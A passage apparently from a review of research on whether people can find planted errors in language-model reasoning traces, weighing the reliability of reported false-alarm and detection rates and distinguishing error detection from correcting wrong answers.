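The differences in false alarms are unreliable, because each participant judged only one problem in each format for this part of the study. Rates of 7.7 and 20.8 percent could mean 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24. The gap between locating 95 and 52 percent of the errors is less likely to be due to chance, but the planted errors differed between formats, and some may have been easier to spot.

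Overload could explain why plans and templates made errors harder to find, since both give readers more material to match against the steps. But the series of smaller problems was also highly structured, and people found nearly as many errors in it as in plain steps.

Lim and colleagues' participants knew they were looking for errors, and the final answer was always right. Someone using a language model at work usually has neither advantage. The study therefore measures whether people can find a mistake in a trace, not whether they can correct a wrong answer. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to measure correction. Participants point out where they think the reasoning went wrong, the model answers again, and the researchers count how many wrong answers become right.
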